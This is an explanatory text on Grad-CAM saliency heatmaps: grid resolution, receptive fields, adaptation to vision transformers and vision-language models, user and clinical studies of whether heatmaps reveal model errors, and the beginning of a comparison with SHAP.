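A finer grid alone is therefore of limited use to Grad-CAM. An early filter for dark edges might respond both at the border of a tumour and along the skull, and because Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, it brightens both or neither. Methods that weight each cell separately, such as LayerCAM, can in principle keep the tumour border bright and darken the skull. This may be why a finer layer helped only such a method in the brain-scan tests of Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues.

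A layer's depth also doesn't reliably indicate how detailed its heatmap will be. Only a few layers of a typical CNN shrink the grid, so several consecutive layers share the same resolution, and combining the last three may add no detail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead consider the deepest layer at each grid size.

### A small lesion on a coarse grid

If the last layer has 7 by 7 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A lesion of 10 by 10 pixels fills about a tenth of a cell. The heatmap has one value per cell, so it cannot show where in the cell the lesion lies.

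Bilinear interpolation does not change this, because it uses only the cell values and not the image. If one cell has the value 1 and all its neighbours have 0, the result is a spot that fades smoothly to zero 32 pixels from the cell's centre, whatever the size of the lesion. The spot is brightest at the cell's centre, even if the lesion does not cover that point. The table gives the chance that a lesion 10 pixels across, placed at random, covers a cell centre.

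| Grid | Cell width | Lesion's area in cells | Chance of covering a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 32 pixels | 0.10 | 10% |
| 14 by 14 | 16 pixels | 0.39 | 39% |
| 28 by 28 | 8 pixels | 1.56 | 100% |
| 56 by 56 | 4 pixels | 6.25 | 100% |

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing layers. A target that fills a share $\rho$ of the image covers about $n = \rho H W$ cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. They recommend adding a finer layer if $n$ is below about four, or two cells in each direction. They base this threshold mainly on their measurements. Geometry alone would give a lower threshold, since a square target one cell wide always covers the centre of a cell.

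On PASCAL VOC, combining the 7 by 7 grid with a 28 by 28 grid raised the share of heatmaps whose brightest point was inside the object. The increase was 21.4 percentage points for objects that filled less than 5% of the image, but only 1.0 point for those that filled more than 35%. The finer layer also improved IoU for small objects but reduced it over the full set. The effect changed from improvement to reduction at an average object size of between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

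The rule explains less about their hardest case. Pituitary tumours fill 1.4% of the brain scan on average, or 0.9 of a cell on the 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the tumour in only 1.3% of cases. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute this to the grid, but the grid allows a hit rate far above 1.3%, because targets of this average size, placed at random, would cover 0.9 cell centres on average. HiResCAM reached 5.7% on the same grid. Grad-CAM's weights, or evidence outside the tumour, probably account for part of the failure. The grid probably contributes too, since adding a 30 by 30 grid raised the score of their own method from 7.3% to 27.7%.

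### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. VGG-16 has five groups of convolutions with filters 3 wide, and a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2 between consecutive groups. For a cell in the last convolution's output, the five groups add 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96 pixels to the receptive field, and the four pooling layers add 1, 2, 4 and 8. With the initial 1, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, but the heatmap shows the cell as a square only 16 pixels wide.

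Deeper networks tend to have larger receptive fields. The documentation for *receptive field*, the software that accompanies the paper, lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. In a 224-pixel image, even a corner cell of ResNet-50 can therefore depend on every pixel.

Pixels near the centre of the field usually matter most, because they reach the cell by more paths. If two layers each add up three neighbouring values, the five pixels in the field count 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 times. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, show that with more layers these counts approach a Gaussian curve. For $n$ such layers with filters of width $k$ and a stride of 1, its standard deviation is

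$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

Twenty layers with filters 3 pixels wide have a receptive field of 41 pixels but a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. The proof covers simplified networks without ReLUs, but in experiments, networks with ReLUs and random weights produced nearly the same shape.

The five-pixel example also shows why an attribution can be exact for cells but not for pixels. If the pixels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3, the cell's value is 3. Crediting the cell with 3 is correct, but the heatmap places that credit over the middle pixel, whose value is 0.

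In trained networks, a cell in the last feature map responds to pixels well outside its own square of the image. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) measured how strongly VGG-16's last feature map responds to each pixel and fitted a Gaussian with standard deviations of 32 and 33 pixels. By this fit, only about 4% of a cell's sensitivity lies within its own 16 by 16 pixel square. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) made similar measurements on images enlarged to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The area that held 99% of the contributions to the central cell covered about 23% of the image for ResNet-101 and 98.6% for a CNN with filters up to 31 cells wide.

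Instead of bilinear interpolation, Kim and colleagues propose spreading each cell's value over the pixels according to the fitted Gaussian. Combined with a separate weight for each cell, this reduced average drop from 46.6% for Grad-CAM to 21.9%. When every method kept exactly half the pixels, the difference shrank from 25 points to 8, so much of the gain came from the larger bright area. The Gaussian describes average sensitivity over many images, so the wider blur represents the uncertainty better but does not show which pixels mattered in a particular photograph.

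### From patches to a grid of tokens

Vision transformers (ViTs), which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020, have no convolutional feature maps. The common model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It converts each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It then adds a class token, which belongs to no patch, to these 196 tokens, for a total of 197.

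The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step passes information between all the tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to the existing tokens. After the last block, a linear layer computes the class scores from the class token alone.

*How does it work with Vision Transformers*, a guide to the library pytorch-grad-cam, explains how to recover a grid from the tokens. The software drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in reading order, in 14 rows of 14. Each position in the tokens' vectors then serves as a channel, and Grad-CAM proceeds as usual. The number of patches stays the same throughout the network, so the grid from an early block is no finer than the grid from a late one.

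### Why the last patch tokens have no gradient

Let $z_0$ be the class token after the last block and $z_1, \dots, z_{196}$ the patch tokens. Leaving out a final normalization, which treats each token separately, the class score is $y^c = w^c \cdot z_0 + b^c$. The patch tokens do not appear in it, so

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196$$

All channel weights are then zero and the heatmap is blank. The patch tokens that enter the last block do affect the score, because the class token still collects information from them. In simplified form, the attention step computes

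$$z_0 = x_0 + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $x_0$ is the incoming class token, $v_i$ is computed from token $i$, and the attention weights $a_i$ are positive and add up to one. The guide therefore recommends taking the tokens from the normalization layer just before this step. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used the same layer in a comparison of 13 explanation methods.

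The equation also shows that averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM rank patches incorrectly. If the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to $v_i$ is $a_i w^c$, so it is large for the patches to which the class token attends. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 2 and 4 in a single channel, with $w^c = 1$. The patches contribute 1.8 and 0.4 to the score. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average gradient of 0.5, which gives 1 and 2 and reverses their order. HiResCAM would return 1.8 and 0.4.

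Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, has no class token and ends with a 7 by 7 grid of tokens. If the network averages these tokens and applies one linear layer, Grad-CAM splits the score exactly among the tokens, as it does for a pooled CNN.

### What attention does to position

Even an exact split among tokens need not be a split among patches, because attention mixes information between tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 6 and 0, and the attention step adds their average to each. The new values are 9 and 3, so the second token now holds information that came entirely from the first patch. If later layers use that information, the heatmap will mark the second patch even though it was empty. In a CNN, such mixing takes many layers and weakens with distance, but a ViT can mix information from opposite corners of the image in one block. Tokens often stay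 related to their own patches because each block adds to the existing tokens instead of replacing them, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six places in a transformer block that could supply the feature maps, and two ways to weight them, using either the gradients of the patch tokens or the gradient of the class token. In a model with 12 blocks, this gives 144 possible heatmaps for one image and class. For a photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps marked the dog, some its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle blocks often gave more plausible heatmaps than the last block.

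Most publications do not specify which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers, and found that 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, while 26 justified their adaptation or cited work that did. A result for "Grad-CAM" on a ViT therefore applies only to the version tested.

### Tests against methods made for transformers

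Nishankar and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with two methods designed for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks to trace how information reaches the class token, regardless of the class. AttnLRP passes the class score back through the network using special rules for attention. In the table, the pointing game uses a box around the object, and a random point would score about 0.6. Sensitivity measures how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. The faithfulness estimate compares the attributions with the change in output when pixels are removed.

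| Method | Pointing game (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.013 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 0.93 | −0.025 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | 0.09 | −0.120 |

Grad-CAM localized objects best but was the least stable of the three. Its sensitivity on ResNet-50 was only 0.27. Rollout's stability means little because its maps are nearly flat. Grad-CAM and AttnLRP both have faithfulness scores close to zero, so the table gives little reason to consider either more faithful than the other.

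Grad-CAM's results depend on the kind of transformer. On EfficientViT-B2, which uses a linear form of attention that requires less computation, its pointing-game score fell to 0.55, below that of a random point. Only 27% of the heatmap's brightness lay on the object, compared with 56% on ViT-B/16 and 18% for a uniform map. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which they say flattens the features by giving every location access to the whole image. That cannot be the full explanation, because attention in ViT-B/16 also spans the whole image.

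*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* provides better evidence on faithfulness. It tested a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The study removed patches by excluding them from the attention computation, so it didn't need replacement pixels, as deletion tests on CNNs do. Two of the methods in the table, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM, combine attention weights with gradients.

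| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.621 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Attention rollout | 0.413 | 0.565 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.525 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.505 |

Grad-CAM did as well as the best method designed for transformers and clearly better than HiResCAM, although averaging discards the attention weights. This may be because gradients in transformers fluctuate from token to token, and averaging cancels some of the noise. Nishankar and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Grad-CAM is more stable than Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16.

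The result comes from 116 scans and a single model with an accuracy of 57%. It also depends on how the test removes patches. With patches painted black instead, all the class-specific methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 on deletion, and removing patches in random order scored 0.355.

Part of Grad-CAM's lead over attention rollout comes from its use of class information. A version averaged over all three classes scored 0.475 on deletion, worse than rollout. But that version also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole decline.

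Newer methods for transformers may do even better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed patches from ImageNet photographs one by one, in order of importance and in reverse order, and scored methods by the difference between the two curves. Its own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382, compared with 0.340 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.269 for attention rollout. The comparison did not include plain Grad-CAM.

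### CLIP and other vision-language models

These tests cover only classifiers, but 54 of the 175 papers audited by Wall and colleagues applied Grad-CAM or a related method to models that combine images and text. One of these models, CLIP, converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures their similarity. Grad-CAM can use this similarity as its target and compute gradients in the image encoder. The text then takes the place of the class, so the heatmap depends on the prompt, as Eshghi and colleagues point out. Two descriptions of the same object may therefore produce different maps.

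Other models, such as BLIP, let the text tokens attend directly to the image tokens. For each word $j$, every attention head $h$ (one of several attention computations that run in parallel) has a weight $A^h_{ji}$ for each image token $i$. These weights form a grid, so the heads can serve as channels:

$$L_{ji} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_h \alpha_{hj} A^h_{ji} \right)$$

Here $\alpha_{hj}$ is the average gradient of the target with respect to the weights of head $h$ for word $j$. This gives a separate heatmap for each word. Wall and colleagues computed these heatmaps for BLIP's image-text matching score and found that the highlighted regions changed substantially with both the word and the layer.

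Text tokens can have the same problem as the last patch tokens. If the score comes from a class token in the text, the gradients for the other words may vanish in the later layers. Wall and colleagues describe a variant that takes the head weights from the gradients of the text's class token and applies them to the attention map of the chosen word.

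## Whether heatmaps help people find errors and judge a model

A heatmap can be faithful to the network but of little use to the person looking at it. Researchers have claimed that heatmaps raise people's trust in a model, help them tell good predictions or models from bad ones, and reveal faults nobody suspected. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a heatmap can raise trust while hiding errors if it makes wrong predictions look as convincing as correct ones.

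People's preference for a heatmap is weak evidence that it is useful. For example, crowd workers found Grad-CAM maps more focused than HiResCAM maps, even on networks where only HiResCAM is exact. Studies that compare what people can do with a heatmap to what others can do without one provide better evidence.

### The original user studies

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 43 workers looked at explanation pictures for photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object. They had to say which of the two each picture depicted. The study used 360 pictures and collected nine answers for each.

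| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% |
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |

Guided Grad-CAM scored 17 percentage points higher than guided backpropagation but only 11 points higher than guessing, which is right half the time when there are two objects to choose from. The task tested whether workers could tell which class a picture was made for. It did not ask them to judge a prediction or a model.

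In the other study, people compared two models, AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16. VGG-16 had a mean average precision (a summary of how well a classifier ranks images for each class) of 79.09, against 69.20 for AlexNet. For each photograph, 54 workers saw one explanation picture per network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2. The average rating favored VGG-16 by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

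The workers therefore favoured the better network with either method, and adding Grad-CAM increased its lead by about a quarter of a point. Selvaraju and colleagues used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so workers could not choose a network by checking which one got the image right. For the same reason, the study cannot show whether workers would have noticed an error. It is also unclear what they responded to. Guided backpropagation barely depends on the weights, so VGG-16's lead with that method may reflect how clean its pictures look.

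Both studies tested Guided Grad-CAM, which fails the randomization tests that Grad-CAM passes, and neither tested the plain heatmap that most users see.

Selvaraju and colleagues also examined photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified and concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Some of these photographs were ambiguous, so those mistakes may have been understandable. But a heatmap that makes a mistake seem reasonable could lead a user to accept a wrong prediction.

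### The doctor and nurse classifier

In the same paper, Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to find a fault in a VGG-16 they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training images were the top 250 image search results for each profession. The network did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy at test time. Its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

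The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses to the training images while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. In the published examples, its heatmaps marked white coats, a stethoscope and short sleeves instead of faces.

The heatmaps helped the researchers find a real problem, and the repair worked. However, a highlight on a face does not show that the network used gender, since it could have used age or a surgical cap. The researchers identified gender as the cause from the pattern of errors and the number of men and women in the training images. Comparing error rates for men and women might have exposed the same fault without heatmaps. This single case, which had no comparison group, shows that heatmaps can help find a fault, but not how often they do or whether they work better than other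 checks.

### Belief in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use explanations to recognise errors. They recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies, which covered Grad-CAM and three other methods. One classifier identified bird species and another used the ImageNet classes. The researchers hid the class names so participants had to rely on the heatmaps rather than their own knowledge.

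In one task, participants saw a prediction with its heatmap and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four candidate classes and chose the class they believed was correct and the class they believed the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM result | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: believed the prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% |
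| Birds: found the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: found the network's class | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: believed the prediction | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet: found the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: found the network's class | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. Suppose a bird classifier is right for 80 of 100 photographs. At the rates in the table, users would accept about 58 of the 80 correct predictions and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the predictions they accepted, 81% would be correct, compared with 80% if they had accepted everything. They would also reject 22 correct predictions.

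When the network misclassified a bird, participants shown the heatmaps identified the class it had chosen about twice as often as chance would predict, but they identified the correct class no more often than chance. The heatmaps gave participants a little information about which class the network chose, but almost none about whether that choice was right. Even a faithful heatmap could produce this result, because a class score contains no information about the true label beyond what the network has computed.

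Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in incorrect predictions. Their study shows how often people believed wrong predictions, but not how much the heatmaps added to that belief, because it had no group without heatmaps. The class names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. A question at the end of the study provides more direct evidence for the claim about trust. Participants said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to the model with explanations. Averaged over all the methods, they wanted 6.2% more accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% more for high-risk ones.

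Participants' confidence in a prediction was also almost uncorrelated with how well the heatmap covered the object. The participants were crowd workers, and Kim and colleagues point out that bird experts might use the same heatmaps differently.

### Learning to predict a classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for new images, including its mistakes. In each of three rounds, their 1,150 participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, some participants also saw heatmaps, some saw none, and a control group saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of an image without using the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests.

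In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that people cannot easily tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the predictions participants saw were wrong. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests.

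| Task | No map | Map unrelated to the classifier | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaf families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% |

On huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM helped more than any of the five other methods in the study, and its advantage over no map was clearly significant. This is the best controlled evidence that Grad-CAM can help people notice a fault they were not looking for. On the leaves, plain input gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image) had statistically significant advantages over no map, but Grad-CAM's advantage was not significant. On the foxes, no method helped, and the Grad-CAM group had the lowest average of any group.

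Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a classifier finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. Users can work out the rule if the highlights lie on snow for "wolf" and on grass for "husky", but if they lie on the ears for both kinds of fox, users still don't know whether the classifier responds to the ears' size, shape or colour. Consistent with this, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But there were only three tasks, and they also differed in other ways, so it is hard to tell whether this similarity was the cause.

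The study measured the heatmaps' faithfulness with deletion scores, which did not predict how useful the heatmaps were. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. This shows that a better deletion score is no substitute for testing a method on people, but it does not show that faithfulness is irrelevant, because deletion scores are a flawed measure of it.

### Faults that nobody has named

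The background was visible in every husky and wolf photograph, so any of the heatmaps could reveal the classifier's shortcut. Many faults show up only in some images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied such faults by deliberately training networks to have them. For example, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a network trained to estimate age from the X-rays learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

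The researchers, who knew about the tag, looked at X-rays that contained it and found that the faulty network's heatmaps marked it. Someone who does not know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where no heatmap can mark it. The blur was hard to detect even for people who knew about it. A highlight on the background does not show that blurring is the reason.

The opposite error also occurred, with heatmaps often marking the tag for networks that did not rely on it. The researchers used the similarity index SSIM to compare heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal map marking only the tag. The scores were between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty network and between 0.46 and 0.61 for the sound one, so a user could easily mistake the sound network for a faulty one.

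These tests covered plain input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, but not Grad-CAM, whose rate of false alarms could be quite different. The problem with X-rays that lack the tag also applies to Grad-CAM, because the choice of images causes it, not the heatmap method.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept the user names, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

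| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the other explanations were ineffective, but SmoothGrad did a little better than that. Its users rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, with or without a warning, unlike people given no explanations. But their rating of 3 for the faulty model is the middle of the scale, and a team whose reviewers all answered 3 might well release the model.

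*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, also from 2022, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the spurious signal is unknown, and concludes more optimistically that some of them may be effective. The two results need not conflict, because an explanation may contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice.

Adebayo and colleagues cite a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which heatmaps were no more effective than a simpler aid, showing people the most similar training images. A developer can also train a model to produce misleading heatmaps while keeping its accuracy, so a plausible heatmap doesn't rule out a deliberately hidden fault.

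### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case of a hidden shortcut in medicine. The researchers trained CNNs to detect pneumonia, using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. A model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

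One reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital would have reached an AUC of 0.861. A network can learn this rule if it can recognise the hospital from the X-ray, and a CNN trained to do so identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai.

Zech and colleagues used heatmaps from CAM, rather than Grad-CAM, to find out how their network identified where an X-ray came from. On some X-rays, the heatmaps marked a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to distinguish left from right. But the network also used evidence from the rest of the image. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in the last feature map were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers had to subtract this widespread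 evidence before the token stood out.

These heatmaps explain a network that recognises hospitals, so they do not establish that the pneumonia model used the token. The researchers also already suspected that hospitals mattered. An experiment without heatmaps gave better evidence that the pneumonia model relied on the hospital. In it, Zech and colleagues trained five models on equal numbers of X-rays from both hospitals and changed only how common pneumonia was at each.

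| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the model performed about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. As the gap between the rates grew, its performance appeared to improve at the training hospitals but got worse elsewhere.

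A heatmap of the pneumonia model might not have shown this. The hospital can be identified from most parts of an X-ray, so a highlight on the lungs could mean that the model had found pneumonia or recognised how the hospital processes its images. The researchers also found one marker only when they went through the images by hand. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines, and the archive stored their X-rays with inverted colours.

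Zech and colleagues note that many NIH X-rays of a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network may learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. A coarse heatmap could still look reasonable because the drain is in the chest.

### Heatmaps compared with doctors' outlines

To help a doctor check a diagnosis, a heatmap should at least mark the abnormality when the model has found it. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested whether eight heatmap methods do this, whether their maps depend on the model's weights, and whether the maps stay stable when a model is retrained. Every method failed at least one test, and all located abnormalities less well than networks built for that purpose. The paper recommends using such a network whenever the doctor needs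 to know the location.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The study covered ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Radiologists drew reference outlines, and three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how well people agree, as *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) explains. All seven methods did worse than these three radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect because its heatmaps are computed on a coarse grid.

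Grad-CAM still locates findings less accurately than radiologists do, even with newer classifiers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used 520 findings from the same Stanford collection of X-rays. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a ViT-B/16. When radiologists marked the most representative point, it fell inside the outline for 88.8%. Over larger sets of findings, the DenseNet's rate was 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% on X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam.

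Some of the hits may be due more to anatomy than to the model. The DenseNet's hit rate for an enlarged heart was 96.4% on NIH X-rays, but the heart is large and always in about the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) proposes a correction that compares each box with copies of it in other positions. If a copy scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence of localization. The paper also applies this correction to the radiologists' boxes, because part of their score could come from typical positions.

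A faithful highlight outside the outline could warn a doctor that the model relied on something else. The warning is useful only if misplaced highlights are more common when the diagnosis is wrong. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localized better when the model was more confident, which suggests that the highlight's position gives some information about whether the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor could get at least part of that information directly from the model's confidence.

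The relationship may also hold between models. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) summarizes a study of lymph-node images that included Grad-CAM. The explanations of more accurate models agreed better with pathologists' annotations (rank correlation 0.81). But the study covered only three networks, and no pathologist tried to pick the best one from the heatmaps.

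### Doctors who read scans with heatmaps

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 asked doctors to judge the heatmaps. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. In 9% of cases, they noticed that the map marked an image artefact. All 100 predictions were correct, so those maps may be useful for spotting correct answers reached on the wrong basis. But the study cannot show whether maps for wrong predictions would have looked less plausible, and in HIVE most people who saw heatmaps for wrong predictions believed the predictions were correct.

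*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) points out that an explanation can make sense to a specialist even if the highlighted region did not influence the prediction, and that the reverse can also happen.

The ratings also depend heavily on the task and the model. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet for three-dimensional scans without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 maps marked a slice that contained the abnormality, and none marked its core.

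In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But by the second reading they had already seen every image, so practice alone could explain the time saved and some of the gain in accuracy. A fair test would vary the order. It would also include a reading with the model's diagnosis but no heatmap, because a heatmap for "cancer" also reveals that diagnosis.

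*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a larger trial with the same three conditions. In it, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with its predictions alone, or with predictions and annotated overlays. The AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right and showed overlays, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times those without AI, and the clinicians were more confident. They did not save a significant amount of time.

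This is better evidence about explanations in general than about Grad-CAM, because Yesil does not identify the overlays as gradient-based heatmaps. The figure of 1.84 also combines the effect of the overlay with the effect of a correct answer from the AI. Clinicians in the trial lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, so an explanation that simply raised trust could improve their results on average. This possibility is often missed in studies of misplaced trust. With a less accurate AI, the same increase in trust could make their results worse.

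Specialists disagree about whether medical AI needs explanations. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts on AI-based biomarkers considered reliable reference labels, performance and generalizability essential, but explainability only recommended. Innani and colleagues themselves think explainability contributes strongly to trust, especially in high-stakes decisions. The pneumonia study supports the panel's priorities, since researchers found the model's drop in performance by testing it at another hospital, which did not require heatmaps.

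## SHAP values for images compared with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM heatmaps and SHAP plots both use colour to mark parts of an image, but the methods behind them differ. SHAP values divide the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline among the parts of the image. For some networks and one choice of baseline, the two calculations give the same numbers.

### The Shapley value

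The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $M$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a group $S$ of them would earn without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The term in brackets is the amount player $i$ adds by joining group $S$. The fractions weight the groups so that $\phi_i$ is the average of this amount over all orders in which the players could join.

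*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the example of a sickness score based on two features, fever and cough. The score is 5 for a patient with only one of the symptoms, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. Adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 5, while adding it after cough lowers the score from 5 to 2. Fever's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, 5 and −3, which is 1. Cough's value is also 1, and the two values add up to 2, the score for a patient with both symptoms.

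### From players to parts of an image

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), treats the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the earnings. A group of features earns the output one would expect from knowing only those features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(z) \mid z_S = x_S \right]$$

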